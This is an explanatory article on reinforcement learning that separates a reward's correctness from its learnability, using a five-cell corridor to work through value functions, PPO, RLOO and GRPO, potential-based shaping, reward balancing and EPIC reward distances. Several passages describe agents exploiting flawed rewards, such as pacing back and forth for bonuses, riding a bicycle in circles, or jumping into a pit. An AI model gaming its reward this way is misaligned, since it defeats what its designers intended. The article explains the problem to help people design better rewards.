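# Learnability of a reward signal as distinct from its correctness

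## Rewards, value functions and two ways to judge a reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a system, called an agent or learner, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use these methods to train robots and game-playing programs, and more recently to adjust language models after their initial training on text. A reward is incorrect if it favours behaviour that the designer does not want. A correct reward can still be hard to learn from, because the agent may need an impractical amount of experience to discover which behaviour earns the most reward. Two rewards with the same best behaviour can differ greatly in how much experience they require, so it helps to distinguish a reward's correctness from its learnability.

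### The vocabulary, in a corridor of five cells

In a simple example, a learner starts at one end of a five-cell corridor, four steps from a goal at the other end. It can step towards the goal or away from it. If it steps away in the starting cell, it hits the wall and stays put. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, introduces value functions with a very similar one-dimensional grid.

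The state is the cell in which the learner stands. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a learner that walks straight from the far end to the goal receives its reward on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729.

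The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. Advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state, and its value functions are written V* and Q*.

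| Steps from the goal | V* | Q* of stepping away | Advantage of stepping away | V if the learner flips a coin at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.656 | −0.154 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.073 | 0.27 |

The last column shows that a value function depends on the policy. The reward is the same throughout, but the far cell has a value of 0.729 for a learner that walks straight and 0.27 for one that wanders.

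The discount factor, γ, also matters. Murphy computes the optimal values of the small grid for three settings of γ. At γ = 0, only the step into the goal has any value, so the values give no guidance in the other cells. At γ = 1, every action in every cell has the value 1, because the learner can always reach the goal later, so the values again favour no direction. Of the three settings, only γ = 0.9 gives values that increase towards the goal.

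### How a critic learns, and what the policy does with it

A learner does not start out with the numbers in the table. Many methods therefore train a critic, a learned approximation of a value function that guides updates to the policy. The training exploits a consistency condition known as the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. In the corridor, 0.81 = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9. For a critic that is still wrong the two sides disagree, and the disagreement on a single step from s to s′ is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

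δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The simplest update adds a fraction of δ to V(s). If the critic is a neural network with parameters θ, training usually minimises the squared error (V_θ(s) − target)², where the target is r + γV(s′) or a longer-range estimate of the return.

Suppose the critic starts at zero everywhere, the learner walks straight to the goal on every episode, and each update adds the whole of δ. On the first walk, the first three steps each have a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The fourth step, into the goal, has an error of 1, so the cell next to the goal gets its correct value. The cell behind it rises to 0.9 on the second walk, the next one rises to 0.81 on the third, and the farthest cell gets its value on the fourth. Information about the reward therefore travels back one cell per episode, which hardly matters with four cells but matters much more when hundreds of steps separate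 a decision from its reward.

Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a critic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the TD error both corrects the critic and gives a one-sample estimate of the advantage. That estimate determines whether the actor makes the action just taken more or less likely. The table shows why this estimate works. With a perfect critic, a step away from the goal at distance 2 has a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, which is exactly the advantage of that step.

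Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), has been the most widely used actor-critic method for language models. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and computes the TD error at every step. It estimates each action's advantage by adding up the TD errors from that step onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 the estimate is a single TD error, which depends heavily on the critic's estimate of the next state's value, while at λ = 1 it is the return the learner actually received, minus V(s). PPO then updates the policy to make actions with positive estimates more likely and the others less likely. Because it makes several passes over the same batch, it also uses clipping to remove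 the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues report an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. The score usually comes only at the end, from a reward model (a learned function that stands in for human judgement) or a check of the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, notes that rewarding only the last token may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The critic also takes a lot of memory and compute, because it is typically a second network about as large as the policy.

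Two popular methods do without a learned value function. They sample several outputs for the same prompt and use the group's rewards to compute a baseline. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought one of them, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), to the training of language models on human preferences. RLOO's baseline for each output is the average reward of the other outputs. Leaving out the output's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method of *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the whole group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the output. If four attempts at a problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the correct attempt an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33, while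 GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58.

Neither method seems to lose much by dropping the critic in this setting. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, plain REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method older and simpler than PPO, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. When they varied λ within PPO, the reward fell steadily as the method relied more on its critic. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradient estimates are less noisy than those of a learner that starts from scratch, and a critic has less noise to reduce. That explanation would not apply to a robot starting from random movements. Still, *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) reports results equal to or better than PPO's on standard benchmarks with a group-based estimate in place of the critic, so the idea can also work outside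 text.

### Correctness and learnability

A reward is correct to the degree that it ranks behaviour as its designer intends. Correctness depends only on the reward and the intention, so changing the training algorithm does not affect it.

Learnability is how quickly and reliably a given learner reaches good behaviour when trained on the reward. It depends on the learner as well as the reward. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is nearly useless for a program that emits random characters, but works fine for a language model that already solves a quarter of the problems. "Good" behaviour can mean behaviour that earns a high return or behaviour that the designer intended. These are the same when the reward is correct, so an experimenter can measure either. When the reward is incorrect they differ, and a learning curve means little unless the reader knows which one it measures.

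A reward can be correct without being learnable. Murphy writes that "even if the reward function is correct, optimizing it is not always easy." The standard example is a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere. If the corridor is lengthened so that the goal lies 100 steps away, the reward is still correct, because the learner is still rewarded for reaching the goal and discounting still favours the direct route. But a learner that starts by choosing each move with a coin flip needs on average 10,100 steps to reach the goal for the first time, against 20 in the short corridor, and until then every reward it receives is zero.

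It is just as easy to build a reward that is learnable but wrong. In the short corridor, adding a bonus of 0.5 for every step toward the goal means that half of all random steps earn an immediate reward, so the learner gets frequent feedback. But from the cell next to the goal, walking in earns 1.5, while stepping back and forth forever earns a discounted total of about 2.37, so the best policy under this reward never enters the goal. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it repeatedly and ignore the match.

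Two rewards can have the same optimal policy but differ in how easily an agent learns from them. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava in the way, changing only the reward. They added bonuses using potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A bonus based on the shortest walkable path to the goal sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) explains that the theoretical guarantee covers which policies are optimal, not how fast an agent learns, so a bonus can satisfy it and still slow learning arbitrarily.

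### Four things that "hard to learn" can mean

People who call a reward hard to learn may mean different problems, and solving one may not help with another.

The critic may be unable to represent the values. A table with four entries holds the corridor's values exactly, but a critic that receives the same input in every cell must output a single number. If all cells count equally, the best number is the average of the four values, 0.86. At distance 2 or 3 the TD error is then 0.9 × 0.86 − 0.86 = −0.086 whichever way the learner steps, so a method that relies on single TD errors gives no reason to prefer either direction. Further training does not help. The gap between the true value function and the closest one the critic can represent is the critic approximation error. A milder version is common in practice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's critic receives only a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells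 around the agent, so positions with different values can look identical. How much harm this does depends on λ. At λ = 1 the estimate includes the actual returns, and the direct route looks better than the detour even with the one-number critic.

A critic with ample capacity can still fail because its training is unstable. Its target, r + γV(s′), contains its own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in one state's estimate spreads to the targets for others. The correct values also change as the policy improves. In the corridor, the far cell's value rises from 0.27 under the coin-flipping policy to 0.729 under the optimal one. In 2000, Konda and Tsitsiklis published the first convergence proof for actor-critic methods with approximate critics. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the proof requires the critic to learn much faster than the actor and places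 a condition on the critic's architecture, and it guarantees only that the updates settle at some point, which may not be the best policy.

A learner may also never receive an informative reward, as in the long corridor. The same can happen to language models. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 outputs per question. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 64 has about a 6 per cent chance of containing at least one success. In the other 94 per cent of groups, all rewards are zero, and so are all advantages. A better critic would not help, since it would have nothing to learn from yet. The learner has to explore more cleverly, start from a better policy, or receive a reward that comes earlier.

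Finally, rewards may arrive on every attempt and the policy gradient may still be nearly zero. Consider a choice between two actions, where the policy picks the better one with probability p and a single adjustable number, passed through the usual logistic function, sets p. The slope of the expected return with respect to that number is

p(1 − p) × (Q of the better action − Q of the worse)

The gradient is tiny if the two actions earn almost the same reward, or if p, the probability of choosing one of them, is close to 0. At p = 0.001 the slope is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. Even unlimited sampling does not change that, because the formula already gives the exact gradient. For language models, the important quantity is reward variance, the spread of rewards over the outputs that the current policy produces for one prompt. GRPO complicates this by dividing by the group's standard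 deviation, which scales small differences, including noise, up to a standard size. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy updates of this kind, notes that the estimate is more or less informative depending on how diverse the group's rewards are, and its formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero when the rewards hardly differ.

The cause of a flat learning curve can't be identified from the curve alone, but some simple checks narrow it down. One is to freeze the policy, collect many returns, and fit the critic to them by ordinary regression. If the predicted values stay wrong however much data and training are added, that suggests the critic's capacity or input is too limited. If the fit succeeds but the same critic's predictions become inaccurate in live training, instability is the more likely cause. Counting the episodes with any non-zero reward tests for missing experience,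 and measuring the spread of rewards for each prompt tests for a vanishing gradient. Only these last two checks apply to RLOO and GRPO, which have no critic.

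## Which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can also add a certain kind of bonus without changing the best policy. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

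F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem seen earlier with the corridor bonus, which made stepping back and forth the best policy. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 report of the same problem. They trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step has a reward of −1, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains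 1. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back loses an extra 3. The round trip then loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

### Why the bonus cancels

Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line, like the sections of a folding telescope. Only the two ends survive:

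shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the episode does end, the designer can remove the term by setting Φ to zero in the final state. In both cases the remaining term is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the learner cannot influence that.

Every episode's return from s shifts by the same amount, so the average return does too. For any policy, V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), so Φ cancels. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best, and the gaps between their returns. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return under the original reward also falls 0.05 short under the shaped one.

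Ng and colleagues considered policies that see the full state, but the guarantee also extends to agents that see only part of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the cancellation happens on every trajectory, however the agent chose its actions. The potential can also change over time. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) rederives this result from an analogy with physics, in which the shaping term is the gradient of a potential and its total along a path depends only on the endpoints, like the work done against gravity.

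### Is potential-based shaping the only safe bonus?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, it changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of environment and original reward. It may leave them unchanged in the designer's own environment.

A reward change that no potential produces can still preserve the best policy, but the designer has to know the layout to rely on it. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the designer subtracts 1 for every step away from the goal. No potential produces this penalty, but walking straight to the goal is still the best policy because the penalty falls only on steps that were already mistakes. Now suppose someone opens a second exit, also worth 1, directly behind the starting cell. Without the penalty, the best policy is to step back through the new exit for a return of 1. With the penalty,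 that step earns 0, so the best policy is to walk the four steps to the old goal for 0.729.

The 1999 proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might lead to any other. That assumption is unrealistic for a grid, where an agent can move only to neighbouring cells. Jenner and colleagues show that, under a much weaker assumption, potential-based shaping is still the only additive bonus sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged. They require only that, wherever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to each. A designer who knows that the environment is a grid but not where its walls are meets this condition.

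### Why the potential must be zero where an episode ends

Many tasks can end in more than one state, and the term γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on what the learner did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 100 and entering the second earns nothing, so the learner should prefer the first. If the potential is 10 in the first state and 1,000 in the second, the shaped rewards for entering them from a state with zero potential are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The shaped reward is then larger for the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

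Setting Φ to zero in the final state solves the problem, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the learner has built up along the way. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping term from the last step of each episode, but that does not work because the same imbalance can occur in the states just before the end.

Time limits complicate this, because an episode that runs out of time stops in an ordinary state. Grześ's rule is to count the potential as zero wherever a trajectory stops, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other trajectories. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at their limit of 324 steps and accepted a small error. With their γ of 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential, but it would be larger with a shorter limit or a γ closer to 1.

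### Three rewards for one corridor

The most informative potential is the optimal value function, with the goal's potential set to zero. With Φ = V*, a correct step from distance 2 in the corridor earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Every other correct step also earns 0, including the one into the goal, where the shaping term of −1 cancels the reward of 1. A wrong step from distance 2 earns −0.171, which is also its TD error under a perfect critic. Every wrong step earns its advantage under the original reward.

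Because the immediate reward now equals the advantage, a learner with no foresight can solve the task by taking whichever action has the highest reward at each step. But the designer has to know V* already, which amounts to having solved the problem. Klassen concludes that, in practice, a good potential approximates V*.

Designers of navigation tasks often use a different reward, −1 for every step until the goal, with nothing special for arriving. This looks like the opposite of a goal reward, since one is all cost and the other all prize, but in the corridor they are the same reward in disguise. If the learner arrives on step T, the goal reward gives a return of G = γᵀ⁻¹. The step penalty gives

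−(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = −1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ) × G

With γ = 0.9 this is 9G − 10. The direct walk, with G = 0.729, earns −3.439, and a learner that never arrives earns −10. The relation is linear with a positive slope, so it also holds for averages, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

| Reward | Step towards the goal | Step into the goal | Step away | Return of the direct walk | Return if the learner never arrives |
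|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Step penalty | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3.439 | −10 |
| Goal reward shaped with V* | 0 | 0 | −0.073 to −0.19 | 0 | −0.729 |

The step penalty is an instance of scaling plus shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that adding a constant c to the potential everywhere except in final states lowers the reward by c(1 − γ) on ordinary steps and by c on the last one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal reward is 1. If the designer multiplies the goal reward by 9 and uses a constant potential of 10, ordinary steps earn −1 and the last step earns 9 − 10, which is also −1.

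The step penalty is equivalent to the goal reward only if reaching the goal is the only way for an episode to end. Suppose a pit next to the starting cell also ends the episode. Under the goal reward, falling in earns 0, so the learner should avoid it. Under the step penalty, falling in immediately gives a return of −1, while walking to the goal gives −3.439, so the best policy is to jump into the pit. A reward equivalent to the goal reward would give −10 for falling in.

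Adding a constant to every reward is risky for the same reason. In a task that never ends, a constant is harmless because it adds the same total to every policy. But the corridor task can end, so a positive constant rewards the learner for staying longer. With 0.2 added to every step, the direct walk earns 1.417 and wandering forever earns 2. By the algebra above, wandering becomes the better policy once the constant exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.11 per step. Smaller constants, including all negative ones, leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

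### Shaping as a different starting point

We can think of a potential as advice about which states are good. A designer could instead write that advice into the learner's initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the two methods are equivalent for a common class of learners.

The proof concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each step it moves one entry by a fraction of the error

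r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Take one learner that starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaped reward, and another that starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives the plain reward. Feed both the same experience, and suppose that so far their tables have changed by equal amounts, ΔQ. For the shaped learner the next error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

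For the other learner it is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are identical. The tables therefore change by equal amounts again. Neither table has changed at the start, so by induction their changes are equal at every step.

The two learners' tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, such as taking the best one or taking it most of the time and otherwise picking at random, depend only on differences between the actions' values. Under these rules, the two learners choose each action with the same probability, so they gather the same experience. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to other temporal-difference methods.

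The equivalence shows why a learner given a perfect potential may still have to try wrong actions. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested Φ = V* on a 25 × 25 grid and found that the benefit depends on the table's initial values. If all entries start at zero, a correct action earns 0 and its entry stays at zero, level with every untried wrong action, so the learner has to try the wrong actions to rule them out. If the entries start slightly below zero, the first correct action rises above the rest as soon as the learner tries it. In the corridor, the starting value has to be between −0.073 and 0, because a lower one would make at least one wrong action look good as well.

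Actor-critic methods have a similar equivalence. Suppose one critic holds the estimates V and another holds V − Φ. The TD error of the second critic on the shaped reward is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the TD error of the first critic on the plain reward. PPO computes its advantage estimates from TD errors, so the policy updates are the same too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar list the conditions: the potential is zero in final states, the critic's estimate correctly replaces the missing future rewards when an episode hits the time limit, and the software does not normalise the rewards. Normalisation breaks the identity because it divides rewards by a running estimate of their size, which shaping changes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* adds that the implementation must give the value estimator the shaped reward consistently,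 both in training and in its targets.

A programmer could enforce the relation by subtracting Φ from the critic's output as a fixed offset. In ordinary training, the critic instead has to learn V − Φ from its inputs, and that function may be easier or harder to fit than V.

Shaping has no effect on the group-based methods RLOO and GRPO when they score whole outputs. All the outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so they share a starting state and shaping shifts every total by the same −Φ(s₀). This shift cancels when the method subtracts the group's average. Shaping can help these methods only if they use the rewards of individual steps.

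### Reward balancing

With Φ = V*, the best action in each state earns 0 and every other action earns its advantage. Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, call a problem with such rewards normal, and they propose solving other problems by moving them towards this form. Their method, reward balancing, changes the reward until always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal, whereas most algorithms keep the reward fixed and improve the policy.

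The basic move raises the value of one state by a chosen number δ under every policy. It adds δ to the reward of each action taken in that state, and reduces the reward of each action that can lead there by γδ times the probability of arriving. This is potential-based shaping with a potential of −δ in that state and zero elsewhere, so it leaves all advantages unchanged. The algorithm repeatedly applies the move in all states at once, choosing each δ so that the reward of the best action in that state would rise to zero if the other states were not adjusted.

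The corridor with a reward of −1 per step takes four rounds. In the first, every state has δ = 1. The step into the goal rises to 0, and every other action ends at −0.9 because it leads to a state whose value has also risen. The second, third and fourth rounds bring the correct step to 0 at distances 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The wrong steps finish at −1.71, −1.539, −1.385 and −0.656 for distances 1 to 4. These are nine times the advantages under the goal reward, because the step penalty is the goal reward on nine times the scale.

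The rewards in this example settle one cell per round, just as information about the goal travelled back one cell per episode when a critic learned it. Reward balancing still has to solve the planning problem. Mustafin and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches value iteration, a standard planning method, in the worst case and is faster in some special cases, such as when actions may leave the state unchanged. A version for unknown environments needs about as many samples as Q-learning, and its work can be split evenly across parallel workers, but it assumes the solver can sample any action in any state at will.

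*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, by Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), is motivated by the general observation that many problems lead to the same comparisons between actions, yet a given algorithm performs differently on them. The size of the difference depends on the algorithm. A solver that looks only at the next reward fails on the goal reward in the corridor but succeeds at once on the normal form. Policy iteration, by contrast, computes a policy's exact values and then switches to the actions with the highest advantage. Mustafin and colleagues show that it takes the same number of rounds on a problem and on its normal form, because it uses only advantages.

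### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Many training methods maximise the return combined with other terms. Some add an entropy bonus, which favours more random choices so that the policy keeps exploring. When training language models, developers often subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. The effect of these terms depends on their size relative to the reward, so multiplying the reward by a constant can then change which behaviour is best.

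For a language model that answers a single prompt, the policy that best trades off reward R against a KL penalty with coefficient β gives each output y a probability proportional to

(reference probability of y) × exp(R(y)/β)

If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy with β = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this to 99.995 per cent. Multiplying β by 10 as well brings it back to 73 per cent, because the rewards and β affect the policy only through the ratio R/β. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1.

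Potential-based shaping is also still safe. It shifts the return of every episode by −Φ(s₀) and does not change the entropy or KL terms, so the order of policies stays the same. The step penalty, however, is the goal reward shaped and then multiplied by 9, and this scaling matters when there is an entropy bonus. Suppose a learner in the corridor receives an entropy bonus with coefficient 0.2. Choosing between its two actions at random for ever then earns 0.2 × 0.693 per step, or a discounted total of 1.39, which is more than the goal is worth. In the cell next to the goal, the optimal policy steps into the goal only about 31 per cent of the time under the goal reward, but more than 99.9 per cent of the time under the step penalty. The two rewards rank all policies alike on return, but a designer who replaces the goal reward with the step penalty has to multiply the entropy coefficient by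 9 to keep the same optimum.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Developers often learn a reward from human data and want to know how far it is from the reward they intended. They usually check by training a policy on the learned reward and looking at its behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a bad policy may mean the reward is wrong, or only that the training algorithm failed to optimise it. Comparing the rewards' numerical values directly does not work either, because rewards with the same best behaviour can have very different values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data.

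Gleave and colleagues' answer is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, S and S′ are random states, and E is the average over them. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds terms in Φ(s) and Φ(s′) that cancel against the averages, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, which removes any difference in scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and at most 1.

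EPIC can detect differences between rewards that comparing trained policies would miss. On a 3 × 3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, because their optimal routes differ if the agent sometimes slips. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return is lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. In a maze task, policies trained on the true reward scored −5.19. Policies trained on a reward model at a distance of 0.026 from the true reward scored −5.47, and those trained on a model at a distance of 0.40 scored −27.3.

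The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matches the true one except near a "mirage", a rarely visited spot that gives more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The standard form of EPIC also needs rewards for transitions that can never happen. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) count at least 10,000 conceivable transitions on a 10 × 10 grid, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They find that EPIC becomes unreliable when most transitions are missing, and propose a variant that handles missing transitions better.

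Nyanhongo and colleagues also suggest using reward comparisons to find a reward that is easier to learn than a sparse one but has similar optimal policies. EPIC can confirm that a candidate is equivalent to the sparse reward, but it cannot identify which equivalent candidate is easiest to learn, because all of them are at distance 0 from the sparse reward. If the definitions of the three corridor rewards are extended consistently to impossible moves, those rewards are all at distance 0 from one another. Yet a learner that considers only the next reward solves the version shaped with V* immediately, while under the step penalty it has no reason to prefer either direction anywhere. EPIC cannot measure that difference because its inputs do not include the learner.

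## Why a critic can fit one equivalent reward better than another

A critic trained on a reward shaped with a potential Φ has to learn V − Φ instead of V. A critic with limited capacity can therefore fit the values well under one reward and badly under another, even if the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data and perfect training, from the errors due to too little data and to imperfect optimisation. For a critic trained on a shaped reward, a natural measure of it is

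min over f of √(average over states of (V(s) − Φ(s) − f(s))²)

where f ranges over the functions that the critic can represent. Changing Φ changes the target, while the set of available functions stays the same.

### A straight-line critic in the corridor

Suppose the critic in the five-cell corridor can output only a linear function of the distance to the goal. The optimal values at distances 1 to 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which lie almost on a straight line. The best fit is 1.0855 − 0.0903 × distance, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.005.

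Shaping the reward with a potential of −1, +1, −1 and +1 at distances 1 to 4, and zero at the goal, changes the values to 2, −0.1, 1.81 and −0.271, but walking straight to the goal is still the best policy. The best straight-line fit to these values has an error of about 0.89, nearly 190 times as large as before.

| Steps from the goal | V* | Best line for V* | V* − Φ | Best line for V* − Φ | Shaped TD error, step towards the goal | Shaped TD error, step away |
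|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 1.595 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.905 | −0.1 | 1.105 | −1.57 | −2.45 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.815 | 1.81 | 0.615 | 2.28 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.724 | −0.271 | 0.124 | −1.47 | −0.11 |

The last two columns show the harm to a method that relies on single TD errors (λ = 0). In the cell next to the goal, stepping away looks better than stepping in, and in the starting cell, bumping into the wall looks better than walking toward the goal. Updates using these estimates would push an optimal policy away from the goal in both cells. Under the original reward, the straight-line critic favours the correct step in all four cells. The harm is smaller at λ = 1, where the correct step still looks better on average but the estimates are noisier.

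Other potentials leave the error unchanged or reduce it. Φ = V* makes the critic's target zero everywhere, which a line fits exactly. A potential that is linear in distance, such as −10 × distance, leaves the error at 0.005, because the critic can account for it by changing its slope. Only the part of Φ that a linear critic cannot represent affects its approximation error.

The critic's target also depends on the current policy. For a learner that flips a coin at every step, the best line fits the original values with an error of 0.045. Shaping with V* lowers the error only to 0.040, because V* gives the values of a policy the learner does not yet follow. Shaping with the coin-flipping policy's own values would reduce the error to zero, but those values stop being the right potential once the policy improves.

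### What to compare the error with

Multiplying all the corridor's rewards by 100 also multiplies the values and the best-fitting line by 100. The error grows from 0.005 to 0.48, but the differences between actions grow in proportion, so the relative error stays the same. Scale can still affect training, for instance through the size of the gradients, but it doesn't affect how well a critic of this kind can represent the values.

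Zhu and colleagues compare functions of different sizes by dividing the mean squared error by the mean squared value, which removes the effect of scale but not of an added constant. In the corridor, for example, the step penalty is nine times the goal reward plus a constant potential. Its values are −1, −1.9, −2.71 and −3.439, and the best straight line misses them by 0.043. As a share of the root-mean-square value, the error rises from about 0.5 per cent under the goal reward to about 1.8 per cent under the step penalty. Yet the critic's TD errors are exactly nine times those under the goal reward, so the ranking of actions and the relative gaps between them stay the same.

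Comparing the error with the advantages is more informative. The smallest disadvantage of a wrong step is 0.073 under the goal reward and 0.656 under the step penalty, about 15 times the critic's error in each case.

### When shaping reduces the error

Tang, Miao and colleagues (*SUAF*, November 2026) proved an exact condition under which shaping does not raise the error of a compressed advantage estimate. The theorem assumes a fixed reference policy. Their method prepares features in advance so that an agent can estimate advantages for a new reward without training a new critic.

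The method splits each advantage into an immediate part, which it computes exactly, and a delayed part, which it approximates with k features. The immediate part is how much the action's immediate reward exceeds the policy's average, and the delayed part is the action's effect on later rewards. An ordinary TD error similarly combines the actual reward for the current step with the critic's estimate for everything after it.

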